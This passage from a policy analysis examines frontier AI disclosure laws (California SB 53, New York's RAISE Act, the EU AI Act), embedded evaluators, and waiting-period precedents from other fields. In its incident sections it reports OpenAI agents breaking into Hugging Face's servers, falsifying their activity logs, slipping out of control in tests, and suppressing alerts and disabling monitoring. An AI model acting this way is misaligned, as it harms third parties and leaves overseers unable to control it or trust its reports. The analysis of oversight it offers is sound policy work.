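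The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This finding is a weak test of Article 93, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. The data on why companies held models back also come from public information, and a company may blame a regulator when its product is not ready.

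The study cannot show how a 30-day or 90-day wait would affect launches, because the EU had no pre-release review for these models. The US directive of 12 June made Fable unavailable worldwide for 19 days, and the study suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

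## What do mandatory disclosure rules change?

Under a disclosure rule, a company can still train a model, release it and rewrite its safety policy, as long as it tells the public or a regulator. California has had such a law for frontier developers since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has been able to fine companies for breaching similar duties since August 2026.

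Mandatory disclosure laws make it harder for a company to quietly drop a safety promise. So far they have done much less to reveal accidents. California's law did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from company announcements, journalists and a lawsuit.

### Why having to announce a change can prevent it

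Suppose a company would gain 10 by quietly dropping a promise in its safety policy. It would lose 15 in reputation if people found out, but there is only a one in five chance of that, so its expected loss is 3 and it drops the promise. If a rule forces it to announce the change, it loses the full 15 and does better to keep the promise. (These numbers are invented.)

A disclosure rule fails if too few people care about what is disclosed. If the company loses only 5 by announcing its decision, it will do so and go ahead. Anthropic published an explanation when it dropped its promise to pause, so a duty to disclose would not have stopped it.

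The company can also break the disclosure rule. Suppose it hides the change, the chance of discovery is still one in five, and discovery brings a fine worth 1 on top of the damage to its reputation. Its expected loss is then 3.2, so it still gains by hiding the change. For hiding to leave it worse off, the fine would have to exceed 35 or the chance of discovery 62.5 percent. A disclosure law therefore needs either heavy penalties or someone who can inspect the company's internal work.

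### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, test models, choose safeguards, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use. Their release reports must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

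Companies may publish the report at the same time as the model, so outsiders get no time to read it first. They may also redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which most proposals about release leave out. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries and incident reports are confidential, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the channel for submitting them.

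New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill lacked specificity, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must publish their frameworks and adhere to them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state could close a gap in the law without waiting for its legislature.

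The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computation in advance, the Commission can learn of a model before it exists. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

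In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that details how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. They give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a full copy of their safety framework and of any update within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. Few people outside the AI Office will see the full versions, whereas California requires companies to publish a document that they may redact.

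| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| **Safety framework** | Company publishes and must follow it | Company publishes and must follow it | Company gives it to the AI Office |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
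| **Highest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, as the governor's office announced in December 2025 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's maximum penalty for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's fullest duties, so California's law depends mostly on companies' concern for their reputations.

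### A rule that the company writes for itself

Before 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its framework. Because the company writes the standard itself, legislators did not have to decide what a safe company should do, and the company cannot easily complain that the standard is unreasonable.

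SB 53 lists topics that a company's framework must cover but sets almost no minimum for what the company must promise. A company does not have to name a capability level at which it would stop, and a cautious lawyer would advise against naming one because a more precise promise is easier to break.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but also lets the company rewrite it. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change, but nobody has to find the justification convincing. A company could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. If the law instead required 30 days' notice before a change took effect, it would work like the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for new economic rules, and a company could not relax a safeguard to deal with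 the model it was about to launch.

A company does not have to put its most demanding promises in the document that the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". In May, OpenAI also published a separate document for its new legal duties.

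Anthropic said in December 2025 that its voluntary policy reflects what it considers best practice, even where that differs from what regulation requires. Keeping voluntary promises separate from legal requirements has a benefit, because companies would make fewer promises if each one could lead to a lawsuit. But it also means that the state enforces only the promises a company is willing to be sued over. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law did not prevent it.

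SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it could be liable. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed this ban by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

An early dispute over OpenAI's framework showed that compliance can depend on how a framework is worded. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The group read the framework as requiring protections against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI said the passage required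 them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Only the attorney general, and not a group like the Midas Project, can bring such a case. If the attorney general does not sue, the company's interpretation of its own framework stands without review by a court.

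### The break-in that OpenAI did not have to report

About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. On 10 August, a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Many people had expected an incident-reporting law to cover this kind of event.

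SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

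The break-in killed and injured nobody and caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only category left that could apply. SB 53 excludes deception of the developer only when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to an independent investigation published more than two weeks after Snow spoke. On that evidence, a lawyer could argue that the deception category applied. The state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a law meant to give early warning should not depend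 on such a close reading of its wording.

Legislators chose this narrow scope. According to the Assembly's analysis, they limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. A narrow definition spares officials many trivial reports, but it can also exclude near misses, which regulators could learn from with the least harm. The EU's code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, with a five-day reporting deadline. The Hugging Face break-in fits that category much better than any on California's list.

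Under the law, the 15 days also start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. According to Perez, OpenAI needed four days to trace the attack to its own agents after Hugging Face stopped it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI asked California to fill part of this gap. It had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's 21 August proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break into a third party's systems and compromise confidential information. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging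 Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura of the software company AI Squared, who warned that the cost of monitoring could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but accepted that such safeguards might be necessary. Applying the duty only to companies above the $500 million revenue line could meet much of this objection, but it would exempt smaller companies whose models can break into a server just as well.

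### What came out anyway

The public has learned nothing so far from SB 53's incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish even an anonymised summary until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

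Much information about AI incidents has become public without mandatory disclosure. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Reuters uncovered a case from May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and then disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

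The largest count of incidents came from a state investigation, which revealed far more than the reporting rule had made public. OpenAI told state investigators that its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests, according to the state's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

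Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about the safety of its testing. The reported claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 allows only fines for breaches of its own duties, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, so the court order matters more to OpenAI than the fines, unless the court counts violations very differently.

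OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California's suit against OpenAI could discourage the openness that the state wants. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that had investigated or published less would have given him less to cite. But Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI left "detailed questions" unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so silence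 did not protect the company either. Legislators could reduce the problem by having courts count prompt reporting in a developer's favour when setting penalties, and by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

### Embedded evaluators

The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests that raising the chance of discovery would help, and embedded evaluators are the most ambitious attempt to do that. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside assessors, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The assessors would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement.

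METR had already worked with partial access. For its first review of Anthropic's February risk report, it read a version with five passages the public could not see, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence it could not publish. In a pilot exercise in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

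A company can hardly disclose problems it does not know about, and outsiders have found some that staff had missed. In the spring, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In the autumn, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's monitoring. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

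Access was much narrower when the subject was the company's own conduct. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. Their report details what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's managers knew or when. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the report did not cover the company's "organizational failures".

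METR's stay at Anthropic from August to October came closest to the arrangement that Amodei described, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of METR's best evidence out of the published report. thezvi concludes that the developers are doing something useful by letting evaluators in, but that they withhold fully employee-like access to protect their intellectual property.

Companies have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access, because an evaluator who works at several developers could carry secrets between them or become a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Better access gives evaluators more information that could be stolen and that a company will want to keep out of the published report.

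Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away or choose which months they may examine, and they can order changes. Even those powers do not guarantee results. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An AI evaluator that depends on a company's invitation is in a weaker position, because the company can decline to invite it back if it publishes something damaging.

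California took a small step towards independent checking in September with two new laws, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One sets up a framework for independent AI audits, and the other creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. A state could go further by giving evaluators a legal right of entry and letting them send their full findings to a regulator, even when the public version leaves some of them out. The company could still protect its trade secrets, but it could no longer decide which findings the government saw.

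### What disclosure has done in other fields

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing each restaurant's latest hygiene inspection grade. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness there with those in the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They concluded that the cards had cut these admissions by 20 percent. Inspection scores rose, and customers' spending depended more on hygiene. The fall in illness was too large to come only from customers switching to cleaner restaurants, so Jin and Leslie inferred that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

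Sixteen years later, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. Illness in Southern California was unusually high before Los Angeles began grading because of the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, and it would have fallen anyway. The same test showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, so the new analysis did not support the 20 percent figure.

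The later study is more convincing, because a method that detects an effect where nothing happened cannot be trusted. It shows that the best-known evidence for grades' effect on health is unreliable, but not that grades are useless. The rise in inspection scores is weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, since an inspector may mark more generously once a bad grade can ruin a business. AI disclosure has the same weakness when a developer tests its own models and publishes the scores.

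Disclosure can also make behaviour worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view sent each of them a suggestion. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average, while those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20. When the guessers learned of this conflict of interest, their advisers' average suggestion rose to about $24.

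The guessers discounted the advice more once they knew about the conflict, but not by enough, and their average guess rose from about $17 to $18. Disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced those of the guessers. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because exaggerating felt fair once the guessers had been warned. A developer that has frankly described a model's dangers in public might likewise feel freer to release it. This is speculation based on a laboratory game with small stakes, but it is a reason to worry about policies that replace a promise to stop with a promise to publish.

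For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to supply it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it to decide better. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that at least one of these steps nearly always fails. People face far too many disclosures to read, and each new one leaves less attention for the rest. They add that legislators keep passing disclosure laws because they cost the state little and provoke little opposition. Such a law can take the place of a rule that would have worked.

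California's history fits the last point well. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. After the governor vetoed it, the legislature passed a transparency law instead.

The rest of the critique applies less well to frontier AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote mainly about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, such as borrowers and patients. Hardly any ChatGPT users will read OpenAI's framework, but the Midas Project did, and so do rival developers, journalists and the attorney general's staff. Disclosure may need only a few expert readers if they can impose consequences for a breach, so it matters that only one public official can sue.

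Disclosure rules can also change a company's behaviour before anyone reads the disclosure. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein tested this in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), with three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them turned it down when they would have to disclose it. Unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, AI developers have a similar choice, since they can fix a problem or hold a model back instead of publishing an embarrassing report about it. The pressure to do so weakens if every rival's report is equally embarrassing, and OpenAI responded to the California lawsuit by saying that every major laboratory has the same problem.

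## What have waiting periods done in other fields?

A waiting period helps only if something useful happens before it ends. An angry person may calm down, a reviewer may find a problem and act on it, or researchers may answer a question that affects whether to go ahead. The United States has used delay for each of these purposes, in handgun sales, company mergers and virus research. It has also set deadlines for the reviewer in drug approval.

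Merger review offers the best support for waiting periods, largely because the reviewers can extend the wait and go to court. The evidence on handgun waiting periods is weaker than the best-known study suggests. A three-year pause on virus research produced new procedures but no agreement about the danger.

| | Who waits | How long | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handguns** | The buyer | Typically 2 to 7 days, in states with a waiting period | The buyer gets the gun |
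| **Mergers** | Both companies | 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more documents | The merger can go ahead |
| **New drugs** | The manufacturer | Until officials decide, with a target date | The drug stays off the market |
| **Virus research, 2014 to 2017** | Laboratories with federal funding | Until the government adopted a new policy | The research stays unfunded |

### Handguns

Handgun waiting periods delay delivery of a gun after someone buys it. Anger and suicidal impulses tend to pass, so a buyer who has to wait a few days may no longer want to use the weapon. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, tested this idea with every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in other states. In simplified form, they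 estimated:

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × (waiting period in force) + other factors

The state effect removes lasting differences between states such as Vermont and Louisiana, and the year effect removes national swings in violence. The other factors include background checks, poverty and the age of the population. The remaining term, β, is the effect of the waiting period. For gun homicides β was −0.186, and since e^−0.186 is 0.83, states had about 17 percent fewer gun homicides with a waiting period than without one. Given the standard error of 0.071, the true figure could plausibly be between about 5 and 28 percent.

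A state that adopts a waiting period may be doing other things about crime at the same time. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. The law forced new waiting periods on 19 states, and the estimate was again 17 percent. But in the simplest version of this comparison, which does not control for background checks or the other factors, the estimate drops to about 10 percent and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Homicides without guns did not change significantly in either analysis, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched weapons.

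The result for suicide is weaker. The main estimates show 7 to 11 percent fewer gun suicides. When Luca and colleagues also allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend, while still controlling for all the other factors, the reduction almost vanished and suicides by other means were about 5 percent higher. Switching methods would not completely cancel the benefit, because guns are more often fatal. About 90 percent of suicide attempts with a gun end in death, compared with 53 percent of hangings, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*.

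After the 2017 study, the crime researcher Phil Cook graded the evidence for waiting periods "a B or B-plus", according to Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*. A later analysis would justify a lower grade. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated the effects of several kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they took effect. Its best estimate was that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 1 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the true effect lay between a 13 percent fall and a 14 percent rise. The 2017 study's estimate of a 17 percent fall is outside that range. The best estimate was a 2 percent fall for gun suicides and a 5 percent fall for all gun deaths, with an 86 percent probability that waiting periods reduced total gun deaths at all.

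Researchers disagree about which deaths a waiting period prevents. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* summarises the research as suggesting fewer gun suicides under waiting periods, with only limited evidence on homicide, which is nearly the reverse of the 2017 result. Waiting periods for handguns probably save some lives, but the 17 percent figure is not settled.

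A cooling-off period would do little for most decisions about AI, because competition continues after the period ends. Managers who want to release a model because a rival is a month behind will still want to release it two weeks later. A short delay might prevent a few hasty decisions, such as bringing a launch forward on the day a competitor announces one, but a company can plan around a delay it knows is coming.

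The end of the Brady wait is more instructive for AI. Officials had used the five days to check the buyer's background. In November 1998 a computerised check replaced the federal wait, and many states then dropped their own waiting periods. The new check normally takes minutes, and if it is unfinished after three business days the sale goes ahead by default, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Faster computers meant that officials no longer needed five days to check buyers, but the wait had also been useful for letting tempers cool. If Congress justified a 60-day wait for AI models only by the time that testing takes, developers could ask it to repeal the law once automated tests took a day, even though the wait would still be slowing the feedback loop in AI research.

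### Mergers

American companies used to complete legally doubtful mergers quickly and quietly, then drag out the lawsuit. By the time a court ruled, the two businesses were so entangled that separating them was impractical. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) recounts one case in which a gas company bought its only potential rival, and the government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976.

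Under the Act, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can merge. If the agencies want a closer look, they send a "second request" for documents, and the companies generally must wait another 30 days after complying. To block the merger, the agencies must persuade a court.

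This design avoids some problems of a fixed review period. Companies that answer slowly only prolong their own wait, and officials can clear harmless mergers quickly and spend their time on the few that worry them. In 2020 companies reported 1,637 mergers and the agencies investigated 169, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024). Very few mergers are blocked outright. The *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) explains that when the government challenges a merger, most companies change its terms instead of abandoning it.

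A 2001 change in the law raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million, which cut notifications by about 70 percent and let economists see what the waiting period had been preventing. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared mergers that no longer had to be reported with larger ones that still did. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply, by 324 a year according to the 2018 appendix. Mergers between companies in different industries, which are less likely to harm competition, barely increased.

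So companies had been avoiding some mergers because they expected officials to review them. A count of blocked mergers would have missed most of the law's effect, since the agencies blocked only about 13 a year before the change and nine a year afterwards. Similarly, an AI review that never stopped a release could still be working if developers fixed problems beforehand because they expected the review.

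Stapp accepts that the change caused more mergers but not that those mergers did harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, but these codes often cover far more than a single market. In 52 of 80 cartel cases from the 1970s, the affected market was less than a hundredth the size of its official industry. Wollmann also acknowledged that exempting small mergers may save money and free officials for more important cases.

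Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis clinics addresses much of this objection for one industry, since patients need a clinic nearby and researchers can measure the quality of care. Exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, made local markets less competitive and lowered quality, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced benefits of about $2 billion. The ratio of benefits to costs would be lower in industries where small mergers are usually harmless.

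Companies also arrange mergers to stay below the reporting threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* found 28 to 45 percent more deals than expected just under it. Several AI laws apply only above a set amount of training computation, and a developer near that amount could stop slightly short of it and lose very little capability. The leading companies train far above these thresholds and would lose much more capability by staying below them. Avoidance is a greater danger among smaller developers, whose models may soon match the abilities that worried legislators when they set the thresholds.

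A wait like this is useful only if the reviewer can act. American merger officials have experienced staff, can demand documents and can go to court before the merger happens. Officials reviewing AI models under Executive Order 14409 can neither extend the review nor block a release. Congress could grant both powers, as some pending AI bills would, but reviewers would still have to test nearly every frontier model at length, because paperwork can't show whether a model can break into a power grid. Merger officials can clear most mergers from the paperwork, which shows whether the companies compete, so their agencies' staffing would be a poor guide to how many people AI reviewers need.

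### Drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Under a law passed in 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviewers, and in return the FDA tries to decide most applications by a target date. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses the date, so reviewers who need more time can take it, though this draws complaints from the company, patients and Congress.

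Those complaints seem to be enough to affect decisions. After the law took effect, approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and drugs approved then were associated with more safety problems once they were on sale. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, and *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, attributes the finding to them. FDA staff disputed their data, and the three corrected some of their figures but stood by their conclusion, so the size of the effect remains in doubt.

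Another possible explanation is that drugs approved just before a deadline were riskier from the start, because reviewers need longer for a drug with troubling data. Drugs approved soon after the deadline help to test this, because their reviews took even longer. If the explanation were complete, those drugs should have at least as many safety problems as the ones approved just before the deadline. If they have fewer, the deadline itself is the likelier cause.

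The finding suggests a weakness in AI laws that refuse a model if officials don't decide by a deadline. Officials under pressure to meet the deadline may approve a model they would otherwise have examined for another month. The public would then have an official statement, based on a rushed review, that the model was acceptable, which could be worse than no statement.

Reviewers of AI models would probably feel this pressure more than drug reviewers do. A drug company submits the results of years of clinical trials, and the FDA judges whether they are good enough. AI model reviewers often have to produce the evidence themselves after the review period starts. METR's investigation of Anthropic, for example, took 78 days.

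Legislators could make it easier for the reviewer to refuse on the last day. The FDA can already extend a target date when a company submits major new data. It also consults outside advisory committees. The same review of research found that the agency usually follows their advice and, when it doesn't, is mostly more cautious than they are. Some researchers think the committees give the agency political cover in controversial cases. An AI regulator would need such cover if it had to tell a company with billions of dollars at stake that 60 days had not been enough.

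### Virus research

In 2011 government advisers reviewed two studies in which researchers had altered a bird flu, H5N1, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The unaltered virus had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Gain-of-function research is research that gives a pathogen new abilities. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces how the government tried to control the most dangerous kind.

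In January 2012, before the US government acted, 39 researchers agreed to stop such work on H5N1 for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year, then ended it themselves a few weeks before the government published its rules for funding the research.

The government's own pause began in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. It stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The government required researchers working under its contracts to stop and asked those with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The policy review was "intended to take 12 months" (U.S. Government, 2014), but the pause lasted 38 months.

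The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that might have to stop. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had covered 21 projects, 10 of which eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. To exempt a project, the head of the funding agency had to determine in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Epstein points out that research that could wait for the new policy was not supposed to qualify. So either nearly half of the projects were urgent, or the agencies funding them interpreted "urgently necessary" loosely.

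During the pause, the National Academies held two symposia and the government's biosecurity board drafted recommendations. A private firm, Gryphon Scientific, delivered an analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016, 18 months after the pause began. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked at the firm, called for basic research on laboratory safety. A pause on virus experiments could not produce that research unless someone paid other people to do it.

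Under the new rules, officials above the funding agency would review each project and ask whether the altered virus could credibly cause a future pandemic, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long warned about this work, called the policy "a small step forward" but thought that such a review should reject these experiments. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright considered the policy's standard for weighing risks and benefits insufficient. After three years, supporters and critics had a procedure they could at least tolerate, but they still disagreed about whether the experiments should happen.

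The people applying the rules also had to predict an experiment's result before anyone had done it. The 2014 pause covered three named kinds of virus, while the 2017 rules covered any work that researchers could "reasonably" expect to create a highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen. Some scientists objected that nobody can know a new virus's properties in advance. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have started. AI developers also have to predict the result of a training run before doing it, which is a reason to set rules for training as well as release.

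Only four projects went through the new review in the seven years after 2017. Officials approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous part of another, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant research may have escaped review. Epstein finds neither possibility reassuring. The rules gave the final decision to more senior officials but relied on others to decide which projects to send them.

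NIH's funding of coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, shows how much depended on that judgment. The agency decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules applied, but added its own if-then condition, which required the laboratory to stop and report back if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and the NIH official Anthony Fauci argued about whether the agency had funded gain-of-function research. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it only for work that required the special review.

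The pause did not resolve the dispute for long. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, where the results could seriously harm society. An outside board will review borderline projects, within 90 days where feasible. The suspension continues until agencies publish guidance and the review system is in place. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish the guidance.

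虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended in the meantime, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Lipsitch told its reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that ending the research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

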